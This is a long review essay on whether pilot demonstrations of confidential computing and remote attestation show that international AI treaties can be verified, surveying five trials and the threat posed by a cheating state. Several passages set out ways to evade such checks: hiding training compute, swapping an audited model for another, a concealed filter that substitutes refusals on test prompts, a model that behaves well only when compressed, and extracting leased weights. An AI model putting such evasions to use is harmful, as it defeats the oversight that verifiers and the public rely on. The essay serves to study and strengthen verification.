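# Do demonstrations with willing operators count as evidence that AI treaties can be verified?

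## What would an AI treaty ask a verifier to check, and what counts as a demonstration?

In arms control, verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI have adopted the idea because, as with weapons, a state that limits its own development while a rival secretly continues may end up worse off than with no agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but neither can rely on the other. It points to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which new approaches to checking missiles helped bring about.

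Most proposals for verifying AI treaties start from computer chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors can count these chips, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy across a border. But a count doesn't show what the chips are doing, and finding out could expose the owner's secrets, including the model, the data and code used to produce it, and users' messages. Some recent chips have security features that may let an outsider confirm what a machine ran without seeing the contents. Several groups have tested these features, always with operators who wanted the trial to succeed. How relevant these trials are to a treaty depends on what the treaty would require and what the trials tested.

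### Three example rules

The literature uses terms from computer security for the parties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a prover, who tries to demonstrate compliance (perhaps falsely), and a verifier, who checks. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier a government body or a third party. The operator, who runs the machines and can physically reach them, also matters here. In commercial cloud computing, the operator and the customer are different firms with different interests, but under a treaty the operator will often be the prover, or a company that the prover's government can give orders to.

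Suppose the United States and China each agree to declare every training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Each state is then the prover for companies on its own territory and the verifier for companies on the other's. The operator is the AI company if it owns its data centre, or the cloud provider if the company rents the machines. A false declaration might understate the size of a run or describe training as inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

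Another rule might let companies deploy only models that have passed agreed safety tests. The prover is then the company offering the model, backed by its government, and the verifier has to know that the deployed model is the one the testers examined. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as a question of authenticity, meaning that the code and the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) must be the same in the evaluation as in deployment.

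A treaty could also forbid undeclared training. The prover would then be the state as a whole, and the operator could be anyone with enough chips, including a ministry or a shell company. The verifier would have no document to examine and would have to establish that no undeclared training had taken place.

All of these rules depend on declarations that are, in the phrase of Baker and colleagues, "correct and complete", and they divide the checking into four tasks. The verifier must establish that the declared computing took place as described. It must establish that the computing obeyed the rule, since a prover may honestly declare something forbidden and hope that nobody notices. It must rule out further, undeclared work in the declared data centres, and it must rule out data centres that nobody declared. A prover who wants to cheat needs only one gap and will choose the task with the smallest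 chance of detection. If a regime would catch 95% of false declarations but only 10% of hidden data centres, its effective detection rate is about 10%. (The rule of thumb ignores a prover who spreads small violations over several tasks, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.)

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified if a treaty took effect today, but could be after about five years of serious effort.

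### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

The cloud industry already has a partial answer to the problem of secrecy. A company that rents machines must ordinarily trust whoever runs them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that while a language model is running, a sufficiently privileged operator can read the user's prompt, the generated text and the model's weights unencrypted in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor built to keep the operator from reading or altering what runs inside. The chip encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. The industry calls the commercial use of TEEs confidential computing. NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computing, has extended this protection from ordinary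 processors to its GPUs.

The variant that is attractive for verification protects both sides' secrets. The prover supplies an encrypted model, the verifier supplies encrypted tests, and both inspect in advance the only program allowed to decrypt them. The hardware runs that program, then signs and releases only the result, which may be just a pass or a fail. This protects the model from theft and keeps the prover from reading the tests. Baker and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted confidential evaluations on such hardware with the AI company Anthropic.

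The arrangement works only if a remote party can tell that the program inside the protected area is the agreed one. Remote attestation is meant to make this possible. The chip gives that party a signed report of which hardware and software started up.

1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, report that the factory burns a unique identity key into fuses in the silicon, where only one dedicated security processor on the chip can reach it. The key that signs reports derives from identities embedded in the same silicon.

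2. The machine measures its software as it starts. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of code, and any change to the code changes the fingerprint. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describe a chain. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and that core can go on to measure an application. Each stage takes the fingerprint of the next before the next one starts.

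3. The chip puts the measurements into a report, together with details of its hardware and firmware, and signs it. The report should also contain a random number that the distant party has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a fresh one.

4. The distant party checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with the chip's vendor. Without that chain, as Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, observes, the signature shows only that some key signed the report. A server that pairs an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs needs two kinds of report, one from each vendor's hardware.

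5. The distant party compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they match, it releases whatever the machine needs to begin work, typically the key that decrypts the model's weights.

Engineers use the word "verifier" more narrowly than treaty writers do. Birkholz and colleagues use it for the component that appraises the report in the last two steps, while a separate "relying party" decides what to do about the result. They also describe attestation as showing that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". Somebody has to define "good" by listing the acceptable measurements, so the report can be no better than that list.

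A matching fingerprint shows that the expected software started, but someone still has to read and test the code to find out whether it is harmless. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an assistant program inside a protected area on Amazon's cloud and confirms by attestation that it is exactly the version she chose. The program then sends each of her prompts to an outside company's model, as it was designed to, so her data leaves even though no protection failed. Similarly, if a setting that the fingerprint doesn't cover can switch off a safety filter, the attestation report will look the same with the filter on or off. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such omissions in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

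The report also contains nothing about what else is running. An operator can start a second virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares the same physical hardware) beside the attested one, and neither can observe the other. A rack of chips in another building wouldn't appear in the report either. Gloria Z estimates how little hardware it would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. One per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs is 100 GPUs. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform 10¹⁷ a second and reach the threshold in 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months. The calculation is rough, as she says, but the problem would largely remain even if it were off by a factor of two or three.

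The report also depends on the chip being sound and its vendor being honest, and both assumptions are much harder to rely on when the prover is a state.

### Confidentiality, integrity and completeness

A check on someone else's computing can offer three properties. Confidentiality means that the check reveals nothing beyond the agreed result. Integrity means that the reported computation is the one that ran. Chip makers often use "integrity" more narrowly, to mean detecting tampering with protected memory, which is one part of the broader property. Completeness means that the check covers all the computing that matters to the rule.

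A scheme can provide confidentiality without integrity or completeness. For example, a data centre's owner could send the verifier a list of hashes every evening, one for each job in the day's log. Mixing a random value into each hash keeps the jobs confidential, because the verifier can't guess their contents. But the scheme has no integrity, because the owner can hash an invented log as easily as a true one, and no completeness, because the owner can leave out a training run.

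The verifier can also pick jobs from the list at random and rerun them in a facility that both sides trust, a method known as recomputation. This gives the scheme some integrity, because an invented job will probably fail to match. It does not improve completeness, because the verifier can pick only from jobs that the owner chose to list.

Inside a TEE, confidentiality depends on integrity, as Gloria Z stresses, because an operator who can swap the program can install one that sends the data out. Even a TEE that works perfectly doesn't establish completeness, partly because the technology was developed for commercial customers. A bank that rents a protected machine wants its data kept private and its program left alone, but it has no reason to care what the cloud company runs on its other machines, as a treaty verifier would.

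The usual proposal for completeness is compute accounting. The verifier establishes how many chips a data centre holds and how much work they could have done, subtracts the work it has confirmed, and checks whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this "a non-trivial argument" for most ways of classifying what chips are doing. The method also requires the verifier to know where the chips are, which they treat as a separate policy goal. They suggest meeting it through physical inspections, cameras and control of the chip supply chain, or through chips that can report their own location.

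### Willing operators and covert ones

A cooperative demonstration is a trial in which the operator wants the check to succeed and does not try to defeat it. This differs from cooperative verification, which is Harack and colleagues' term for any method that requires the prover's active participation, unlike satellite photographs or spying. A state can take part in cooperative verification by admitting inspectors and answering all their questions, and still lie or hide something.

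Cryptographers classify participants by how badly they may behave. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes two older models and adds a third between them. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Protection against such a party is suitable only where the participants "essentially trust each other". A malicious party may do anything. The new model is the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat in any way but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes conduct in many business, political and diplomatic settings. A participant in a cooperative demonstration behaves, at worst, like the semi-honest party.

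Their definition replaces absolute security with a number, the deterrence factor ε, which lies between 0 and 1: if a party tries to cheat, the others detect it with probability at least ε. Cheating can still succeed. One of their own protocols shows where the number comes from. A party sends several scrambled copies of a computation, say ℓ of them, and the other side opens all but one, chosen at random, to see whether they are sound. A cheat who doctors a single copy escapes only if that copy stays closed, a chance of one in ℓ. With a further safeguard that splits each input bit into m random shares, the factor comes to

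ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

Setting both ℓ and m to 3 gives ε = 1/2, and setting both to 10 gives about 0.9, so designers can increase deterrence by requiring more checking.

How likely detection must be to deter cheating depends on the stakes. Let ε be the probability that cheating is detected, G what a state gains from undetected cheating, and L what it loses if exposed. In the simplest model, the state is deterred when εL exceeds (1 − ε)G, or equivalently when ε exceeds G/(G + L). Detection must be more than 50% likely if the state values the gain and the loss equally, and more than 80% likely if it values the gain at four times the loss. Nobody knows the real values of G and L for advanced AI, though people who expect the technology to decide the balance of power will put G very high.

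A verifier that detects a violation also has to convince outsiders. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a stronger form of covert security, in which honest parties can produce a certificate proving to anyone that a particular party cheated, without exposing any honest party's private data. A government that accuses another of breaking a treaty would want such a certificate.

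An operator who openly resists monitoring might cut the power to the equipment or turn inspectors away. Chip features do not prevent this. Gu and colleagues note that TEEs do not protect availability, so whoever controls the host machine can shut the service down at will. But everyone can see the shutdown, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as the nuclear non-proliferation system does. Covert operators are a harder case for a treaty because they keep the equipment running and continue to submit reports.

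### Four things a demonstration might be evidence for

Whether demonstrations with willing operators count as evidence is several questions, and the same trial may provide strong evidence on one and almost none on another.

A trial may be evidence that a tool runs on hardware people actually use without slowing it too much. For example, Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same AI workloads on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. The protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1–3% and eight-GPU training by 10–13%, while poorly configured software lost 30–40%. These results are useful to anyone who fears that verification would cripple a data centre. However, the study "does not audit any security property". It assumes that the protection works and measures how much it slows the workloads.

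A trial may also be evidence that organisations will use the tool. A successful pilot shows that legal concerns, security concerns and release schedules did not stop at least two organisations from taking part. Commercial products supply some of the same evidence. Gloria Z sees a sign of market demand in the private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil, which rely on protected virtual machines. But a firm that adopts the technology to reassure its own customers has not agreed to admit a foreign government's auditors, so the evidence shows willingness only under particular terms.

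Another quantity to measure is the false alarm rate, the probability that the check flags an operator who has done nothing wrong. Willing operators are good subjects for this, because every alarm raised against an honest operator is false. Even a check that errs once in 10,000 uses would, if applied to a million jobs a day, raise a hundred groundless suspicions daily between states that already distrust each other. Ordinary hardware often behaves in ways that could trigger false alarms. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier work could leave a protected GPU in a stale state in which it showed 100% utilisation while doing less work and drawing more power than it should. One early run seemed to show a 16% slowdown on a workload whose true slowdown was 2%, so they began rebooting the machine before every measurement. A verifier who compared power use with declared work might well have suspected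 that machine's operator of hiding something.

The last quantity is resistance to cheating, the probability that the check catches an operator who is trying hard to evade it. The deterrence factor expresses this probability, and a treaty between rivals would chiefly depend on it. For a cryptographic protocol, Aumann and Lindell can prove a lower bound that holds against every cheating strategy, under stated mathematical assumptions. No such proof is possible for a data centre full of chips, cables and employees, so a red team, a group assigned to attack the system, has to estimate the probability. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and red teaming as separate pieces of unfinished work. They expect that determined provers will probably be able to get around both the chip-based methods and the external monitoring devices until these are much further developed.

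## What did the demonstrations with willing operators do and find?

Pilot programmes are so far more advanced than red teaming. Between 2023 and 2026, developers demonstrated five working systems for checking AI computations remotely and published accounts of them. Two of the demonstrations let an outside organisation test a model while each side kept its own material secret. The other three dealt with certifying how a developer trained a model, showing that a test result applies to the model people actually use, and leasing a model to a customer who must not copy it. In every case, the people running the machines wanted the demonstration to work.

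### Getting two organisations to approve one computation

The confidential evaluation that Baker and colleagues mention, between the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic, took place in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share, conducted it with staff from both organisations. In the scenario, Anthropic wanted to protect a model and the Institute wanted to protect its test questions, but both used public substitutes. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released publicly in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the Institute's private tests.

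The computation ran on a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both in their protected modes. Each organisation also ran OpenMined's PySyft software on its own server, which held its asset and a fake version of it in the same format.

A researcher writes the test code using the fakes, without seeing either original, then submits it with rules on which inputs it may use, when it may run and who receives the output. Both organisations read the code and can check the attestation report for the shared machine. If both approve, their servers send the real assets to the TEE over an encrypted channel. The TEE runs the code, delivers the result (in this trial, to the researcher who proposed the test) and shuts down.

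With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on the computation, which ran five rows of data through a tiny model. Half an hour would matter little for a treaty's annual test of a new model, but a verifier that wanted to check thousands of jobs a day could not ask officials from both sides to approve each one.

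Trask and colleagues set out to assess how far the participants trusted the arrangement, how usable it was, and how long each organisation needed to collect its internal approvals, and they write that the pilot "is not about the attestation process". They published the length of the call but not the time taken for approvals, which could easily be longer for a government body and an AI company. Participants found that the process exposed too much technical detail and asked for something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture (how its layers fit together), which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. The team expected that larger clusters of protected GPUs might leak information through the timing of their communications.

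Anyone could already download both assets, so nobody would have lost anything if the protection had failed during the call. OpenMined announced a successor to the pilot in 2026, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. It credits the pilot with useful feedback on missing security and usability features, but says the pilot did not reach the "central milestone", which was for two organisations to protect their actual confidential assets in this way.

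### A test with real secrets

OpenMined claims that milestone for two evaluations, announced in August 2026, of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one with test prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's government AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own private prompts for eliciting harmful content in Singapore's context.

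The evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from Google because if test questions get into a model's training data, a good score may only show that the model has seen them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint technical report on the trial, cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage for about half of 31 models. Evaluators testing a commercial model usually send every prompt to the developer in readable form and rely on a promise not to keep it. Google did not want to hand over the model's weights.

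This test used material that was valuable to its owners. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* explains that its AILuminate benchmark grades chat systems on their responses to hazardous prompts in twelve categories, and that half of the more than 24,000 prompts are private. AVERI's test drew on a reserve set that no model had ever processed. It covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI held the keys to the prompts and the model's answers, and its staff graded the answers.

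All this ran on a single rented server in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU, both in protected mode. A TEE protects a customer from the cloud provider, but the main design problem, which was new compared with 2024, was that two customers who did not want to show each other their code had to share one protected machine. If Google's code for running the model is secret, the evaluator cannot read it to check that it won't copy the prompts and send them out.

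In the 2026 report, Trask and colleagues propose a solution based on the fact that programs are built from smaller and smaller functions, down to elementary steps such as adding two arrays of numbers, which give away no trade secrets. The owner may black out sensitive lines if a checking tool confirms that they call only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the prompts, without knowing what it computes. Evaluators can hide parts of their grading code from the model owner in the same way.

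Both evaluations ran to completion. The technical report gives no prompt count, scores or running time, and it takes its figure for the slowdown caused by the protection, less than 5%, from a 2023 NVIDIA article. (Asad and Grunseid's measurements on newer chips suggest that the figure is reasonable for well-configured inference.) So the main finding is that the organisations were willing to take part. Google's legal, security and engineering staff agreed to load a commercial model into the system, and two outside bodies agreed to expose prompts that would lose much of their value if they leaked. Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing overhead as the main bottleneck, which matches the experience of 2024.

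Google took a smaller risk than this may suggest, because the weights never left its own cloud. Even if the TEE had failed, the weights would still have been on a machine Google ran. Only the prompts moved onto somebody else's hardware, so the trial is better evidence that evaluators will trust a TEE than that AI companies will.

MLCommons had already run confidential tests of encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's system. This test was new because it combined a large commercial language model with a closed benchmark. Government interest has also grown. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to work on confidential evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

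### What the evaluators had to trust

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. According to the technical report, this assumes that the protection can be broken only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. That assumption is reasonable for a bank renting a server, because the cloud company has little to gain from the bank's data and a lot to lose. But in the Gemini trial, the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google, which owned the model being tested and also operated the machine it ran on.

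The design described in the technical report takes this seriously. Every layer of software above the chip maker's own firmware comes from public source code, and anyone who compiles it gets an identical copy with an identical fingerprint. Each participant checks the attestation report itself, so nobody has to rely on a central service. The trial departed from that design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

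- Google could not run Flash-Lite using only open-source components without more engineering than the project allowed. Some proprietary code therefore stayed in the system without outside inspection or a check against the list of permitted operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system exactly, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. They could read the source code and the published fingerprints, and an external party had validated the build process.
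- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Each departure weakens the assumption that cheating would require the chip maker's help. Code inside the TEE handles the prompts unencrypted, so uninspected code could leak them. The attestation service may be a bigger gap. If evaluators learn only from Google that a genuine TEE is running the expected software, a dishonest Google could vouch for an unprotected machine without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues say more mildly that the arrangement increases the trust placed in Google, and they plan to revisit these points.

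There is no sign that Google did anything of the kind, and a company announcing a new way to earn evaluators' trust has strong reasons not to be caught reading their prompts. But Google had those reasons before the trial too, when evaluators relied on contracts and promises not to keep logs. The TEE made cheating harder, but the evaluators still relied partly on Google's interest in behaving well.

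The technical report is not independent of Google. Half of its thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google, Microsoft, Meta and several others for early funding of PySyft. This is normal for a joint engineering project, but a treaty inspection body could not be organised this way.

The evaluators also had to trust Google about which model they were testing. Google streamed the weights into the TEE, and the published procedure contains no step for comparing them with the weights used in the public service. The list of permitted operations does not help, since it only restricts where data can go. A hidden filter that recognises dangerous prompts and substitutes a refusal could be built entirely from permitted operations. This is a side issue for a trial about keeping benchmarks secret, because Google could just as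 easily substitute a different model through its ordinary interface, but it would be central to a treaty rule that companies may deploy only models that have passed a test.

### Tying a test result to the deployed model

A prototype from the University of Cambridge addresses that problem. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) imagine a model provider that won't share its weights, an auditor that won't share its tests with the provider, and a cloud that neither trusts. Their method has three stages.

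1. If the model is too big for the TEE, the provider loads it into one that compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. The TEE signs a statement that the compressed file, identified by its hash, came from the original file, identified by its own hash.

2. For the audit, the provider and the auditor send the encrypted model and the encrypted tests to a fresh TEE. The tests run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps malicious code in the model or the tests from tampering with the rest. The TEE then signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the tests and the score, and this goes into a public log.

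3. When the provider offers the model to users, it loads the model into another TEE, which compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer can take the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The Gemini evaluations lacked the third stage. With it, a provider could not have one model audited and then serve another through the same attested service unless the provider defeated the TEE.

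Cambridge's researchers also assumed a stronger opponent than the other groups did. Their threat model includes an attacker who controls the machine, can copy its memory, can restore it to an earlier state, and can infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing (side channels). It excludes attacks that only interrupt the service. Schnabl and colleagues argue from the design that the system meets each of their security goals, but they did not test the prototype against such an attacker. Their experiments measured cost, speed and benchmark scores. They concede that a user may be able to extract the model by asking it enough questions.

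For the experiments, the team ran a quantised version of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect a virtual machine on an ordinary processor and did not support GPUs. They sent 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic output, then repeated the tests on unprotected machines.

| | Protected processor | Unprotected, same number of cores | Unprotected, same price per hour | GPU, unprotected |
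|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their protected audit cost 2.2 times as much as a CPU run and 21.7 times as much as a GPU run, but the second ratio is for an *unprotected* CPU. By their own prices, the protected audit cost about 48 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the GPU run. Most of that gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and the researchers expect a version built on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times the unprotected rate. Later measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that even this estimate is too high for inference.

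An audit needs to identify a model by its hash because test scores are too imprecise to distinguish similar models. The same quantised model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the knowledge test in three runs, which the researchers attributed to randomness in how the model picks its words. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, chance alone shifts a result by about two percentage points. A provider could swap in a different model of similar quality without a noticeable change in the score, whereas a hash would reveal a change to a single weight.

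Quantisation weakens the link further, because the scheme lets an auditor treat the compressed model's result as a fair approximation of the full model's. In the experiments, the full-precision version scored 6 to 10 points higher on general knowledge, though it also had room for longer inputs. A deceptive provider could look for a model that behaves well only when compressed, and the signed statement linking the two files would still be accurate.

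Amazon both designs the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud, so users don't have the protection of a separate chip maker and cloud provider that are unlikely to collude. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several companies' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it prefers. This would make the result harder to forge, but it would also make the model and the tests easier to steal, because they would sit in several TEEs and breaking any one of them would leak both. The trade-off would be especially hard for rival states if each trusted only hardware from its own side.

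### Certifying how a developer trained a model

A rule on the size of training runs needs evidence from earlier in a model's life. Mithril Security, a French start-up, built a tool called AICert to provide it, working with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that a verifier generally cannot confirm a developer's account by retraining the model, because the same code and data can produce different weights each time. They propose having trusted hardware record the training as it happens.

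AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most servers already have. After the usual start-up measurements, the TPM links the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished weights and signs the result. The developer gets a certificate that connects the weights to a specific training procedure and dataset and a stated amount of computing.

Millet, in *AICert v1.0*, traces the project to PoisonGPT, an earlier demonstration in which Mithril showed that someone could tamper with a model and pass it on to unsuspecting users. This sort of certificate helps against that problem because the hash no longer matches if a stranger alters the weights after certification.

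The published prototype covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original. A treaty threshold would mostly concern the original training. The prototype also works only with data publicly available online and only on GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. Aguirre and Millet add that no third party has audited AICert and nobody has yet tested its robustness. A year later, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to securing AI systems, described AICert as still under development in August 2025 and warned against using it in production.

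The restriction to public data matters because a verifier can confirm that a hash belongs to a particular dataset only if it has the dataset, and AI companies treat their training data as a trade secret. A TPM does not solve this problem, because it records what the machine loaded but does not hide the contents from whoever runs the machine. Mithril planned next to combine AICert with protected GPUs, which would address part of the problem.

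Some claims about AICert also go beyond what a hash can show. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off), but they list detecting poisoned models and datasets among the problems still to be addressed. Mithril Security advertises the certificate as irrefutable proof that a model comes from a "trustworthy and unbiased training procedure". The certificate can establish which dataset the developer used, but someone still has to examine that dataset.

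Like any attestation report, the certificate doesn't cover anything else the developer runs. If a regulator required a certificate for every deployed model, a secret second run would be harder to exploit because its model would have no certificate. But a state could use that model for its own military or research purposes without ever showing it to a regulator.

### A borrower who runs the machine

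The oldest demonstration assigns roles closer to those in a treaty than the others do. In the Future of Life Institute and Mithril's first joint project, an AI "custodian" wants to lease a powerful model to a "borrower", who will run it on the borrower's own machines. The borrower is therefore the operator, and the custodian does not trust it. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) lists three requirements: the borrower must have no direct access to the weights, the custodian must receive reliable reports on how much computing the borrower does with the model, and the custodian must be able to switch the model off remotely in a way that the borrower cannot disable.

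The developers packaged the model inside a TEE on an Intel processor, using SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Because the weights are readable only inside the TEE, the borrower can use the model only through the custodian's software, which also sends the usage reports and responds to the off-switch.

The design is interesting for a treaty because it gives a limited form of completeness. As long as the weights cannot escape, every use of the leased model passes through the meter, so the custodian does not need to search the borrower's buildings for other copies. The method depends on the custodian having a secret the borrower needs. It would not work for a model the borrower trained itself, because the borrower already has those weights and can run them anywhere. The same problem applies to rules on a state's own training runs.

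If the TEE fails, all three guarantees fail. A borrower who extracts the weights once can run them on unmetered machines indefinitely, without the theft showing in the usage reports. The developers say the system was not ready for deployment because it ran on ordinary processors, which are slow for AI, and because "specific hardware attacks" still needed countermeasures. They released a demo, the code and documentation. The security firm Quarkslab had audited the underlying software, BlindAI, but no one tested the lease itself by acting as a dishonest borrower. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to allied countries, which would have some reason to copy the models and to hide that they had done so.

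### Who could have cheated

The demonstrations differ in what they put at stake and in who had the opportunity to cheat.

| Demonstration | Hardware | What was at stake | Who could have cheated | Properties the demonstration exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lease, 2023 | Intel SGX processor | A model, in a demo | The borrower, by extracting the weights | Confidentiality and integrity, plus metering of one model |
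| AICert, 2024 | TPM on a Microsoft cloud machine | Nothing secret; public data only | The developer or Microsoft, by falsifying the record | Integrity of one declared fine-tuning run |
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | AMD processor and H100 in Microsoft's cloud | Nothing secret; GPT-2 and five public rows | Microsoft or either participant, with nothing to gain | Confidentiality, using stand-ins |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Amazon Nitro, no GPU | Nothing secret; an open model | Amazon, the provider or the auditor, all hypothetical | Confidentiality and integrity, with the result tied to later use |
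| Gemini evaluations, 2026 | Intel processor and H100 in Google's cloud | A commercial model and unreleased prompts | Google, by reading prompts or swapping the model; the evaluators, by taking weights | Confidentiality with real secrets, and part of integrity |

None of the published accounts describes anyone assigned to defeat the system. The last column therefore lists mechanisms that ran as intended, which is weaker evidence than withstanding an attack. Only the Gemini evaluations involved a party that had a real secret within reach and some motive to take it, since a developer can raise its scores by learning the questions. Even there the motive was small, and the evaluator could not have confirmed a suspected leak from the result alone.

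Apart from the metering in the model lease, the demonstrations did not address completeness. In each case the participants agreed on one computation and checked only that, which was all they needed. The Cambridge design can show a user that a particular answer came from an audited model, but it cannot show that the provider isn't also running an unaudited service for other customers.

The two OpenMined projects could have measured a false alarm rate, but they did not report one. Neither account gives how often an honest machine failed attestation, a software update changed a fingerprint without warning, or a participant had to restart the process. Trask and colleagues hope that future versions will spare users the "complex dependency hashes and keys" they had to handle in 2026, which suggests that such problems were common enough to be a nuisance. Logs from a few dozen honest runs would have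 given treaty designers a first estimate of how often to expect such problems.

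## What changes when a state owns the chips and wants to cheat?

In all five demonstrations, the people who could have cheated had little reason to. According to Gloria Z, the threat model of commercial confidential computing (the attackers that designers expect a system to withstand, and what each can do) centres on a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners. Under a treaty, she writes, the adversary is a state that wants to train capable models in secret. It may have had sole access to the data centres before any inspector arrived, and it has large intelligence services and leverage over chip vendors. A government can also order companies to help and forbid them to talk about it. It can buy more chips of the same type and practise attacking them in private for as long as it likes.

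A verifying government that gets its own equipment or software into a rival's data centre might use it to steal models, so an honest prover also needs protection.

Commercial pilots can set most of this aside because they rely on four assumptions, each of which a rival state could break.

| Assumption in a commercial pilot | Who breaks it under a treaty | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not attack its own machines | An owner with unlimited physical access | Integrity, and the confidentiality of anything the verifier puts on the machines |
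| Both sides trust the chip vendor | A vendor under pressure from its government | Integrity, if the government is the prover; the prover's confidentiality, if it is the verifier |
| The attestation service is neutral | A cloud provider that runs the service and answers to the prover | Integrity, and then confidentiality |
| All the relevant machines are on the table | A hidden data centre, or hidden work in a declared one | Completeness |

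### An owner with the run of the building

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four attackers: another customer on the same machine, an administrator who controls the machine's software, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, including anyone powerful enough to coerce suppliers. In a commercial cloud these are usually different people with different interests. A state that owns a data centre is both the administrator and the physical attacker, and if it has influence over a chip maker, it may be the supply-chain attacker as well.

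Chip makers sell trusted execution environments (TEEs) as protection against the administrator, but ANSSI concludes that they are not secure enough even for this when the administrator carries out targeted, active attacks. Part of the reason is that ordinary operating systems trust the hardware they run on. Inside a TEE, messages from the hardware pass through software that the administrator controls, so developers have to treat each one as a possible attack. Information also leaks through side channels, such as patterns in how a program uses memory, and vendors do not claim to prevent all of these leaks. The agency observes that researchers have regularly bypassed the protections in the ten years since they appeared.

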